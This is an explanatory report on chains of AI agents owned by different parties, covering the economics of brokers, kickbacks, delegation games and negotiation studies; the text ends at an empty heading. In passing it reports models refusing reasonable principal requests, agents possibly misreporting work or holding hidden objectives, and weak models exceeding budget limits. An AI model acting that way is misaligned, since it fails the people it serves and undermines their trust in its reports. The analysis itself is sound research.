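# Delegation chains between AI agents that belong to different owners

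## What a cross-owner delegation chain is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can send messages, use other companies' services and spend money as well as answer questions. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an agent differs from ordinary software because it acts on decisions that the model makes as it runs, whereas a programmer fixes the behaviour of ordinary software in advance. An agent can decide to delegate part of its work to another agent. A cross-owner chain is a sequence of one or more delegations in which at least one is between agents with different owners.

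In such a chain, a person's assistant can do its honest best for her and she can still get careless work, overpay, or lose track of who holds her documents, because the agents further along answer to other people. How well her wishes are carried out at the far end is a question in the debate on gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government by small steps, without any AI system seizing power, as AI takes over the work those institutions used to need people for. One proposed protection is to give everyone a loyal AI representative, but this protects people less if only the first agent in the chain is loyal to them.

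### Principals, agents and owners

The words *principal* and *agent* come from law and economics, where they describe people. For example, someone selling a house is a principal, and her estate agent is an agent. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for coordinating agents that answer to different people, applies the words to software. It defines a principal as whoever an agent acts for and answers to, which can be a person, a team, an organisation or an automated system with delegated authority. So an agent in the middle of a chain can be both a principal and an agent, because it works for the party before it and gives instructions to the party after it.

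Agency law imposes duties on anyone who acts as an agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, turns five of these duties into events that a program can check in a log. Loyalty means never binding the principal to terms worse than her limit, and obedience means taking no binding step that she hasn't authorised. Confidentiality means protecting her secrets and weak points. Candour means making no false claims on her behalf, and diligence means continuing to push when the other side stalls. An agent owes all five duties to its own principal and owes much less to the other side.

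The *originating principal* is the person whose request starts a chain. Her *assistant* is the first agent in it, and we assume from here on that it is loyal to her. A *hired agent* is one that belongs to another party and takes on part of the task. Its *owner* is the person or company whose interests it exists to serve. The owner need not have made the underlying model. For example, a translation firm might rent a model for its agent from the same AI company that supplies the originating principal's assistant, and the two agents would then share a model but work for different people. *Intent* is everything the originating principal wants from the task, including what she never wrote down.

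*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. A party subcontracts when it accepts a task and then hires another party to do some of it. Each agreement covers only the two parties who made it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in a chain from A to B to C, A has no contract with C and can hold only B to account.

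### Own sub-agents and other people's agents

An assistant with a large job can start its own sub-agents, give each a share of the work and combine the results. All of them serve the same person. Sub-agents can still duplicate each other's work or contradict one another, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, lists incomplete context, stale memory and mistranslated instructions among the reasons an agent departs from what its principal wanted. None of these problems requires a selfish agent, and nobody profits from them. An assistant with access to the logs can find the mistake and start that share of the work over.

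Delegating to an outside agent can fail in all those ways and in some new ones. Qian and colleagues argue that when agents answer to different principals, nobody has the authority to impose a solution if they disagree. The agents may follow different goals and safety policies, and some may have reason to misreport what they did. No single organisation holds the whole record of what happened. South finds that common login and permission standards work well inside one company's systems but may fall short when an agent crosses into another's.

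Most of the cases in *MPAC* concern agents that meet as equals, such as two engineers' coding agents that edit the same files. A hired agent differs because its owner has accepted a job for money. The hiring side has some leverage, since it can refuse to pay or take its next job elsewhere, but it can't see what else the owner has told the agent to do. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change in economies where agents act for many people and firms, with objectives that the delegating side doesn't know.

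### Ana's records

Ana's mother is moving abroad to live near her and has her first appointment at a clinic there on Monday. Ana asks her assistant to get 400 pages of family and medical records translated by Friday for at most €900, and says the documents must not be reused.

Ana wants more than she wrote in that sentence, and she didn't write the rest down anywhere. Above all, she wants the drug doses to be right, since a doctor will act on them. She also wants her mother's name spelled the same way on every certificate. Some sixty pages are in a doctor's handwriting, and where a word is illegible she would rather see a gap than a guess. If she had to choose, she would take the medical pages on Friday and the marriage certificate the week after.

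The clinic accepts only translations that a second party has reviewed, so the assistant hires a broker's agent. Suppose the broker's agent quotes €850, then hires a translation agent for €500 and a reviewing agent for €150, which leaves the broker €200. Each agent has different information about the job.

| Agent | Whom it serves | What it knows about the job | How its owner gains if it does less |
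|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Ana | Her request, and whatever her mail and calendar show about the clinic | No gain, by assumption |
| Broker's agent | The broker | 400 pages, medical and civil; Friday; €850; no reuse | Cheaper subcontractors leave a wider margin |
| Translation agent | A translation firm | 400 pages; Thursday noon; €500; "confidential" | Less computing per page, no human help with the handwriting, and 400 pages of training data if it keeps them |
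| Reviewing agent | A review firm | The originals, the translation, and a form with a box for pass or fail | Reading 40 pages costs about a tenth of reading 400 |

Ana's words about reuse were replaced by a term with a different meaning, although nobody lied. The assistant passed on her words unchanged, but the broker's agent works from its owner's standard order form, which has no field for reuse, so it ticked "confidential". Ana used "reuse" to mean any use beyond this job. The translation firm takes "confidential" to mean that it won't publish the pages, so it may keep them to improve its own model without thinking that it has broken a promise. Tomašev and colleagues describe more generally how an agent carries out any request that breaks none of its safety rules, so a small mismatch passes from A to B to C without any agent asking about it.

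The clinic visit was left out earlier, at the first link, for a decent reason. A broker who knows that Ana can't wait past Friday can charge her more, and her mother's appointments are private. But without that information, the translation agent can't tell that a dose matters more than a marriage certificate, so it gives every page the same effort.

Ana would probably rely most on the reviewing agent, but the broker pays the review firm. If the agent finds forty errors on Thursday night, the broker misses the deadline, and a review firm that often makes brokers miss deadlines can expect less work from them. A pass also looks the same on the form whether the agent read 40 pages or 400.

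The gains in the table's last column go to the agents' owners. The translation agent's owner, for example, receives the money and writes the agent's instructions, which include a ceiling on the cost per page and a rule for when to call in a human. The owners in the middle also have a reason to hide the rest of the chain from Ana's side. Tomašev and colleagues note that B may not want to expose its supplier to its client. If B is a broker and Ana's assistant learns the name of the translation firm, the assistant can go there directly next time and save the €200.

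### Why an aligned assistant does not make the chain aligned

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what some party wants. People often don't name the party, which does little harm when there is one user and one system. In a chain, leaving the party out hides conflicts between owners. Ana's assistant can be aligned with Ana and the broker's agent with the broker, and because each is aligned with its own owner, they work against each other on price.

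A well-made agent, it seems, would treat everybody decently and wouldn't cheat Ana, whoever owned it. That would rule out the worst conduct, such as inventing a translation of a page the agent never read, but it wouldn't resolve ordinary conflicts of interest. An honest estate agent, for example, doesn't tell the buyer the lowest price the seller would accept, and nobody thinks less of him for it.

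Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading language models in this kind of position. Each model got a briefing from its principal, including facts to keep private, and then dealt with a counterparty who probed, flattered and invented deadlines. In one case, the principal is selling a car for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and the agent fails her if it lets the buyer learn the lower figure. Nine of the models failed their principal in at most a fifth of the trials, and one failed in between a fifth and a half. The other three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from the principal. Chatbots learn to help whoever they are talking to, and Li and Shi conclude that this is the wrong aim for an agent whose principal is outside the conversation.

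In Ana's case, the broker's agent is the seller and her assistant is the buyer. A broker's agent with a perfect score would never reveal that the translation costs the broker €500, and it would hold its price however much the assistant pleaded for Ana's mother. Training it to be more loyal makes it serve the broker better. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training for this kind of loyalty, argues that loyalty is a property of an interaction, so supervisors have trouble judging it from an agent's surface behaviour. For example, a refusal to name a lowest price can be loyal or disloyal depending on who asked. The paper also argues that existing alignment objectives give limited guidance once outside parties with other interests are involved.

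Assuming a loyal assistant overestimates present systems, since even the better models in the tests sometimes leaked information or gave in. It is still the right starting assumption, because if Ana's wishes get lost even when her own agent is faultless, a better assistant alone won't solve the problem.

### What exists in late 2026

There is little public evidence of chains like Ana's, with a subcontract and four owners, running at any scale, though the parts exist at very different stages of development.

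Messaging is the furthest along. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025, lets an agent publish a description of what it can do, so that other agents can find it and send it tasks. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations, many of which sell the software. It also reports live use in several industries but doesn't quantify it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes specific uses. Huawei's built-in phone assistant, Celia, can use A2A to hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect with phone assistants in this way, for messages and calls. This is delegation between owners, but the chain is short. The user has chosen both the phone and the app, whereas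 Ana has never heard of the translation firm.

Shopping agents get more attention, but they mostly deal with shops rather than other agents. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from its retail site.

Marketplaces where agents find and pay for each other's services are harder to judge, because the available numbers mostly come from their *operators*, the companies that run the marketplace, assistant service or payment system through which agents meet. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, opened a marketplace called Agentic.Market in April 2026. According to the news site TFTC, Coinbase reported about 69,000 active agents and $50 million in total payments around the launch, but these figures cover the underlying payment system, not sales in the marketplace. Public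 registries also overstate how many agents are usable. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found more than 170,000 agents in one blockchain registry by May 2026, of which only some 12,000, going by their percentages, had a valid file and a working address. At a developers' event in Abu Dhabi in October, agents paid each other for services through a marketplace. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) puts the total for all agent-driven transactions at the event, including coffee purchases, at a little over $1,000.

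The payment figures need the most care. In x402, the most widely used system for such payments, a server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's software pays in a digital currency tied to the dollar and receives what it requested. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on a single blockchain. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the rival firm TRM Labs, counts 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and asks how many came from agents. These payments total $52.7 million, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then excludes addresses that pay themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which removes about half of the money.

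Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million appears to be payments by agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. The range is wide because a scheduled script and an AI agent leave identical traces. Hodge distinguishes them by whether a payer varies its purchases, but acknowledges that this method may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same thing. Even if it misses most of them, the sums are far smaller than the headlines suggest.

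Many of these payments are also small purchases rather than payments for hiring anyone. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes one piece of software buying from another, often a single data request or a little computing time. If a data request fails, the buyer loses a few cents. Ana would have €850 at stake, divided among three companies, and Visa finds no settled way to reverse a payment that goes wrong when agents pay other agents down a chain.

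## The economics of chains with several principals and agents

Economists call a single link in a chain like Ana's the principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent for some work, and the agent knows things that the principal doesn't. Hidden information is what the agent may know before the deal, such as what the work will cost it. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards out of the principal's sight, such as whether it checks a handwritten page twice. In both cases, the principal usually pays more than the work costs. The difference is an *information rent*, the extra payment a party earns because it knows something the payer doesn't.

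### One buyer and one translation firm

A simpler version of Ana's job has one translation firm and no reviewer. The translation is worth €1,000 to Ana. The firm knows its own cost, but her assistant knows only that the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €1,000. The assistant makes one offer, which the firm's agent accepts or rejects.

The agent accepts an offer of *p* euros if the firm's cost is below *p*, which has a probability of *p*/1,000. Ana then gains 1,000 − *p*, so her expected gain is

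(1,000 − *p*) × *p* / 1,000.

The two factors *p* and 1,000 − *p* always add up to 1,000, so their product is largest when they are equal. The assistant therefore offers €500, the agent accepts half the time, and Ana gains €250 on average.

If the firm's cost is €100, it collects €500 and keeps €400 as an information rent. Asking for the true cost wouldn't help, because a firm that expected to be paid its stated cost would have reason to overstate it. Ana also loses some deals that would benefit both sides. For example, a firm with a cost of €700 turns down €500, although both would be better off at €850. The assistant still shouldn't raise its offer, because it would then pay the higher price to a low-cost firm as well.

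Hidden action produces a rent too. Suppose careful work costs the firm €100 and careless work costs nothing, and that Ana detects careless work half the time and then refuses to pay. If she offers a payment of *W*, the firm earns *W* − 100 from careful work and an average of *W*/2 from careless work. Ana therefore has to offer at least €200, twice the cost of careful work, to make it worthwhile for the firm to be careful.

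### Adding brokers

Now put a self-interested broker between the assistant and the translation firm, and suppose the broker knows no more about the firm's cost than the assistant does. The assistant offers the broker *P* euros on delivery. The broker's agent offers the firm *q* and keeps the difference if the firm accepts, so its expected profit is

(*P* − *q*) × *q* / 1,000.

This is the same problem the assistant faced, with *P* in place of €1,000, so the best *q* is half of *P*. The firm therefore accepts with a probability of *P*/2,000, and Ana's expected gain is (1,000 − *P*) × *P* / 2,000. At every price, this is half of what it was before, so her best offer is still €500. The broker's agent passes on €250, the firm accepts a quarter of the time, and Ana gains €125 on average.

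A second broker treats the first broker's offer in the same way, and so on down the chain.

| Brokers | Ana offers | The firm is offered | Chance that the job gets done | Ana's average gain | Brokers' average gain, all together | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €500 | €500 | 50% | €250 | – | €125 |
| 1 | €500 | €250 | 25% | €125 | €62.50 | €31.25 |
| 2 | €500 | €125 | 12.5% | €62.50 | €46.88 | €7.81 |
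| 3 | €500 | €62.50 | 6.25% | €31.25 | €27.34 | €1.95 |

With *n* brokers, Ana's average gain is €250 divided by 2 to the power *n*. The average combined gain of all parties, brokers included, also falls, from €375 without a broker to about €219 with one, because many worthwhile jobs no longer happen. Ana offers €500 however many brokers there are, so she can't tell from the price how long the chain is. She would notice only that more of her jobs find no taker.

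Ana's assistant adds no halving of its own, even though it stands between her and the broker. A loyal assistant takes no margin and chooses the offer that is best for her, which is the same €500. If the assistant pursued its own profit, Ana's gain with one broker would fall from €125 to €62.50, so its loyalty is worth as much to her as removing a broker. But the assistant can't undo the broker's halving. If it raises the offer to €700, the broker's agent passes on €350, and Ana's average gain drops to €105. A better assistant could help only by changing the arrangement, for example by finding the translation firm and dealing with it directly.

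In the fuller version of Ana's story, the broker's agent quotes a price and the assistant responds. The same thing happens in reverse when the sellers set the prices and don't know what the job is worth to the buyer. Suppose the firm's cost is zero and Ana's value is equally likely to be anything up to €1,000. If the firm sells directly, it asks €500 and she buys half the time. If it sells through a broker, it still asks €500, but the broker raises the price to €750 and she buys a quarter of the time. Mookherjee's survey of this branch of economics, *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006), describes the general effect as a cascade. The party at the bottom earns a rent on what it knows about its own cost, and the party above it earns another on what it knows about their dealings.

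Careful work also gets more expensive with each tier. In the hidden-action example, Ana had to pay the firm €200 for careful work. A broker can pay the firm that €200, or it can pay nothing for careless work and hope that Ana doesn't notice. If Ana pays the broker *P*, it earns *P* − 200 by buying careful work and an average of *P*/2 by accepting careless work, so she must pay at least €400. With two brokers she must pay at least €800, and with three €1,600, which is more than the translation is worth to her. These figures assume that withholding payment is the only possible punishment.

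### What the halving depends on

The factor of exactly one half comes from the uniform costs. If costs cluster near the top of the range, so that the chance of a cost below *p* is (*p*/1,000)⁴, each broker passes on 80% of what it receives, and Ana's gain falls by 59% per broker. If costs cluster near the bottom, so that the chance is the square root of *p*/1,000, each broker passes on a third, and her gain still falls by 42% per broker.

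The brokers' ignorance matters more. Suppose the broker has hired the same translation agent a thousand times and can predict its cost exactly. The broker then offers the firm exactly that cost, and accepts Ana's €500 whenever the cost is lower. The job gets done half the time and Ana gains €250, as if she had dealt with the firm directly. Only the firm is worse off, because the broker takes its whole information rent. Brokers' agents that keep records of every job may predict costs almost this well, at least for routine work.

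Competition between brokers removes the halving too. If the assistant promises €500 to whichever of ten brokers delivers, the brokers have to outbid one another for the translation firm, and their offers rise towards €500. Because software can easily ask ten brokers, competition is probably the best reason to expect smaller losses in real chains than in the table. Competition has this effect only if the ten brokers are separate and don't all pass the job to the same second broker.

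A broker may also be worth its margin. Mookherjee reviews models in which one well-informed middleman sells the buyer two inputs that she would otherwise buy from separate suppliers. If the inputs are substitutes, the buyer loses, because the two suppliers no longer compete. If each input is useless without the other, she can gain. Ana's clinic accepts only reviewed translations, so a translation firm and a review firm that sell to her separately each ignore the sales that the other loses when its own price is high. A broker that sells both takes those lost sales into account. Mookherjee warns that the proof of this benefit needs quite restrictive assumptions about how costs vary.

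Long chains of command have a similar problem inside firms. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, find that private information makes a hierarchy costlier to run the further the person with the information is from the person who decides. Production is inefficient even though everyone behaves rationally. Their earlier working paper (1990) also found that how inefficient it is depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price. A hierarchy needs rents to function, so a firm with a long one may not survive in a competitive industry. By the same reasoning, competition should shorten chains of agents, but only if buyers can tell a long chain from a short one. Ana can't tell them apart by price, because she sees the same price either way.

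### When a chain can match a direct deal

All these calculations use simple prices, where the buyer pays one sum on delivery. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) allows more elaborate contracts and reaches the opposite result. Under certain conditions, a principal who contracts only with the first contractor and lets it hire the second does exactly as well as one who contracts with both.

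This is the best she could hope for in their setting. A theorem called the revelation principle holds that a principal can copy the outcome of any chain by having every party report what it knows directly to her and then follow her instructions. The theorem assumes that messages cost nothing, that the parties don't collude, and that the principal can commit herself in advance. On those assumptions a chain can equal direct contracting but never beat it. Mookherjee lists three conditions under which it does equal it:

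1. The principal can observe either how much of the work the first contractor does itself or what it pays the subcontractor.
2. The principal signs with the first contractor before it contracts or communicates with the subcontractor.
3. The first contractor is indifferent to risk, and nothing limits the losses it can bear.

In Ana's example, the assistant could promise the broker the full €1,000 on delivery, instead of €500, and charge it €250 on signing. The broker would then face the same choice Ana faced in the direct deal. Its best offer to the translation firm would be €500, which the firm accepts half the time, so the broker would expect to earn €250, just enough to cover the fee. Ana would keep the €250 whatever happens. That equals her expected gain in the direct deal, so adding the broker would no longer halve it.

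The arrangement stops working if the broker's agent can talk to the translation agent first. The broker's agent will then sign with Ana only after the translation agent has agreed to a price, so it never pays the fee for a job that fails. A fee paid only on successful jobs amounts to a discount for Ana. The broker clears €750 on delivery and offers the firm €375, which leaves Ana with about €94 on average. Her best response is to raise the fee to €500, which returns her to the €125 of the simple model. The same happens if the broker can't afford to lose €250 on half its jobs, since it can then pay the fee only from the proceeds of successful ones.

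The condition about observation matters when the first contractor can do some of the work itself. If the broker had its own translation model, it would keep too many pages in-house, even where the specialist is cheaper, because a larger share of the work brings it a larger rent. Ana's side could correct this by subsidising the pages that go to the specialist, but only if it can see which pages those are or what the broker paid for them. A pure middleman can't keep pages in-house, so in Ana's simplified case the conditions that matter are the order of signing and the broker's ability to bear losses.

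*Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) extends the analysis to hierarchies with several layers. As Mookherjee describes the scheme, contracts first pass down the hierarchy. Cost reports then go up, with each manager adding up those from below, and production targets come back down. If the three conditions hold at every layer, and the work divides neatly into departments and sub-departments, extra layers cost the principal nothing.

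Agent markets seem to meet these conditions poorly. The order of signing is the easiest to break, since a broker's agent can collect quotes from fifty translation agents before it answers the assistant. Mookherjee already considers this hard to prevent between ordinary firms. Software has made observation easier, because it can log which pages went where and at what price, but Tomašev and colleagues noted that a broker may have reasons to hide its supplier from its client. A large company with thousands of jobs a day could bear the losses, putting up €250 on each job and relying on the average, but a small operator with €40 in its agent's wallet couldn't. Mookherjee thinks the result fits best where the first contractor is a large firm with ample funds, which in an agent market would favour the biggest brokers. According to Melumad and colleagues, the requirements for monitoring and for the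 order of contracting are generally necessary as well as sufficient, so failing them should cause some loss.

Chains can outperform direct contracting when detailed information is hard to communicate. A translation firm, for example, may know more about which pages are difficult to translate than it could put into a quote. Mookherjee cites earlier work with Melumad and Reichelstein in which a first contractor uses such local knowledge to divide the work better than the principal could. For certain cost functions, this gain outweighs the loss of control, but only when the same three conditions hold. AI agents can exchange long messages easily, which weakens this argument for brokers, though those messages may still reveal information the agents' owners want to keep private.

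### Kickbacks

Besides buying and selling, the broker supervises, because it chooses the translation firm and decides whether the work is good enough to pass on. In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of how such supervision can fail. In the model, a principal has a supervisor who may find evidence about the agent doing the work, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide that evidence.

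Suppose the translation firm saves €120 by not having a human read the sixty handwritten pages, and the broker's agent finds out from the job log. If the agent reports this to Ana's assistant, the firm must pay for the human reader. The firm will therefore pay up to €120 to stop the report. If the broker's fee is the same whatever its agent reports, a kickback of €50 is enough. The broker gains €50, the firm keeps €70, and the doctor gets a translation based on guesses about what the pages say.

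Ana's side can outbid the firm by promising the broker a bonus of more than €120 for evidence of skipped work. Anything that makes a kickback harder to pay reduces the bonus needed. If hiding a kickback uses up half of it, €120 from the firm is worth only €60 to the broker, and a bonus slightly above €60 is enough. The scheme relies on Tirole's assumption that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. A broker that could edit the log might falsely accuse an honest firm to collect the bonus, or threaten to do so.

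A kickback can take the form of a discount. The firm can charge the broker €50 less for the next customer's job, on an invoice Ana will never see. Mookherjee notes that most models assume the colluding parties have a long-term relationship that makes them keep their secret bargain, while the principal has only a short formal contract. This is roughly Ana's position, since she needs only one set of records translated, while the broker and the translation firm may deal with each other every day.

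Collusion also undermines the remedies for the halving. If Ana's side subsidises the pages that the broker sends to a specialist, the broker and the specialist can overstate the number of pages and share the subsidy. Economists disagree about whether the threat of collusion makes chains better or worse than direct deals. Mookherjee describes a 1998 model by Baliga and Sjöström in which leaving one worker to pay the other is often the best that the principal can do. In his own 2004 model with Tsumagari, the principal always does worse by handing control to one supplier than by keeping it, because a subcontractor with a direct offer from the principal can refuse poor terms from the first contractor. For Ana, this would mean that her assistant keeps a direct offer open to the translation firm while working through a broker, which it can do only if it knows who the firm is.

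### Loyal agents that leave everyone worse off

Tirole's model has one principal at the top, whereas every owner in a cross-owner chain is a principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models situations with several principals. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Their choices together produce an outcome, which each agent and each principal values in its own way. Control fails when an agent doesn't serve its own principal, and cooperation fails when the agents serve their principals but hinder one another.

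A small example shows the second failure without the first. Ana and a stranger, Ben, both need the same translation agent this week. Going first is worth €500 to each of them, and going second is worth €100. If only one of them pays €100 for priority, that person goes first. If both or neither pay, the agent tosses a coin to decide the order. Ana and Ben each have a perfectly loyal assistant.

| | Ben's assistant doesn't pay | Ben's assistant pays |
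|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant doesn't pay** | Ana €300, Ben €300 | Ana €100, Ben €400 |
| **Ana's assistant pays** | Ana €400, Ben €100 | Ana €200, Ben €200 |

If Ben's assistant doesn't pay, Ana's assistant gets her €400 by paying and €300 by holding back. If Ben's assistant pays, Ana's assistant gets her €200 by paying and €100 by holding back. Ana's assistant therefore pays, and Ben's assistant pays for the same reasons. Ana and Ben each end up with €200, when they could each have had €300 if both assistants had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though each assistant did what was best for its owner.

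Sourbut and colleagues construct a two-player game in which each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake, but the only stable outcome is almost the worst possible one for the principals. In another of their games, the stable outcome is still close to the worst even though the players' preferences become almost identical as the number of options grows.

To separate these failures, they define four measures, each between 0 and 1:

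- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposed. The preferences are first put on a common scale, because multiplying all of someone's scores by ten changes nothing about what they prefer.
- *Individual capability* is the share of the attainable benefit that an agent secures for itself, given what the other agents do.
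- *Collective alignment* is how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the total.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get beyond the worst stable outcome of selfish play, towards the best total they could reach.

Any three of these can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value, so a high score on one says nothing about the others. Making Ana's assistant more loyal raises individual alignment and leaves collective capability where it was. The main theorem of the paper sets an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best total result. In words, it is

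shortfall ≤ misalignment + individual mistakes + failure to cooperate + unequal weighting.

The last term covers efficient agreements that favor one person too much. Suppose the two assistants agree never to pay for priority and always to let Ben go first. This agreement is efficient in the narrow sense that nobody can improve Ana's position without worsening Ben's. But if Ana's records are far more urgent than his, the agreement is wrong because it gives Ben's wishes more weight than the total would justify.

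Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations on randomly generated games. The principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and in small games alignment mattered more than capability, because agents with few options coordinate easily. They found alignment much easier to estimate from data than capability, but their method requires data on what both the agents and the principals got out of each outcome, which a broker is unlikely to provide for its own side.

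The model lacks many of the defining features of a chain. Principals never act, no one hires anyone else, and each principal has exactly one agent, which rules out common agency, where one agent answers to several principals. Its main distinction still applies to the example of tiered prices, where every agent was loyal to its own side and made no mistakes. With one broker, Ana gained €125 on average, the broker €62.50 and the translation firm €31.25. Suppose instead that Ana offered €600 and the broker passed on €450. The firm would accept 45% of the time, and the average gains would be €180 for Ana, €67.50 for the broker and about €101 for the firm, so all three would be better off. But the broker's agent won't pass on €450, because it is loyal to the broker, who earns €90 on average if it passes on €300 after Ana offers €600.

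## What happens when agents with different owners bargain

Real agents haggle, and some are better at it than others. The calculations so far leave this out and assume that every agent finds its best offer. Ana will pay up to €900, and the broker needs at least €650 to pay the translation and review firms. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and the price they agree on depends partly on how well the two agents bargain. A loyal assistant will try for the lowest price in that range but may not get it.

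### Project Deal

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the AI company ran a market for second-hand goods in its San Francisco office. Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each got a $100 budget. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with their owners.

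Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which copy was real only after a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in their things and exchanged them.

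The comparison between models comes from the two mixed markets, whose deals were never carried out. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so some of the price gap may come from finding better opportunities rather than from bargaining.

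Participants didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. Their fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold in their Opus market higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku market higher.

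The evidence that people don't notice is weaker than the evidence on prices. The 17 to 11 split favours Opus, but with only 28 people, it would have taken 20 to 8 to rule out chance by the usual standard, so we can't tell from the survey whether people noticed a difference. But participants saw the results of all four markets side by side before ranking them, while a real customer would see only one.

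It's also hard to know how far the price results apply to other markets. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and the sums were small. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and a professional broker has more reason to exploit an advantage than someone selling to a colleague. Anthropic also developed and sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the more expensive one gets better deals.

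### Whether the stronger model always wins

An earlier simulation, described in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern at much higher prices. Nine models haggled in pairs over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Buyers with weak agents paid 1–2% more than in deals between two strong agents, and sellers with weak agents received 7–14% less. These are percentages of the price, so the sellers' losses were a larger percentage of their profit.

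The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model was selling, but changing the seller's model moved it by 14.9 points when the weakest model was buying. If this held for translations, Ana's price would depend more on the broker's choice of model than on her own.

Zhu and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer ones in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knew the demand for a product and a seller who didn't had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu measured each side's share of the joint profit. The table shows the buyer's share when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini played both roles.

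| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

As in Project Deal, the stronger model did better in either role. Upgrading the seller's agent left the buyer 6.7 or 14.4 points worse off, while upgrading the buyer's agent left the buyer 2.7 or 10.4 points better off. The seller's model therefore mattered more, as it did in the older study, but the difference was smaller.

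Each side gains from using a better model, whatever the other side does. But if both upgrade, the buyer's share falls from 41.9% to 37.9%, and both sides pay for the more expensive model. This resembles Ana and Ben both paying for priority, but it isn't quite as wasteful, because better models also find better deals. Across the three developers in the study, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the available joint profit, and the middle tier achieved 96.4%.

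An agent's ability no longer predicts its bargaining results well when the two agents come from different developers. Google's Gemini-3-Pro won two thirds of the profit when it bought from the other companies' best models and almost half when it sold to them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also a top model, kept only 27% when it sold. Ana's assistant and the broker's agent could easily come from different developers, so paying for a more capable assistant might help her less than Project Deal suggests.

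In these studies, each model bargained against another model, so a good result could mean a skilled agent or a poor opponent. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 negotiations against a simulated opponent with preset limits and behaviour. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but still differed in how much they gained from it. Differences in opponents therefore don't fully explain why some agents bargain better than others.

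Owners may also widen the gap on purpose. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a way to train an agent to negotiate with several buyers at once, using reinforcement learning, in which the agent practices repeatedly and is rewarded for good results. A broker that negotiates all day could recover the cost of this training quickly. Ana couldn't, but the company behind her assistant might do the training for all its customers.

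Agents have become less likely to accept prices outside their owners' limits. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the weakest models sometimes bought above their budget or sold below cost, against their instructions. Liang and Xu found that the oldest and smallest models in their study accepted a loss for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top models. An up-to-date assistant is unlikely to agree to €950 when Ana's limit is €900, but it may still agree to €850 when €750 was possible.

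### Tough talk and patience

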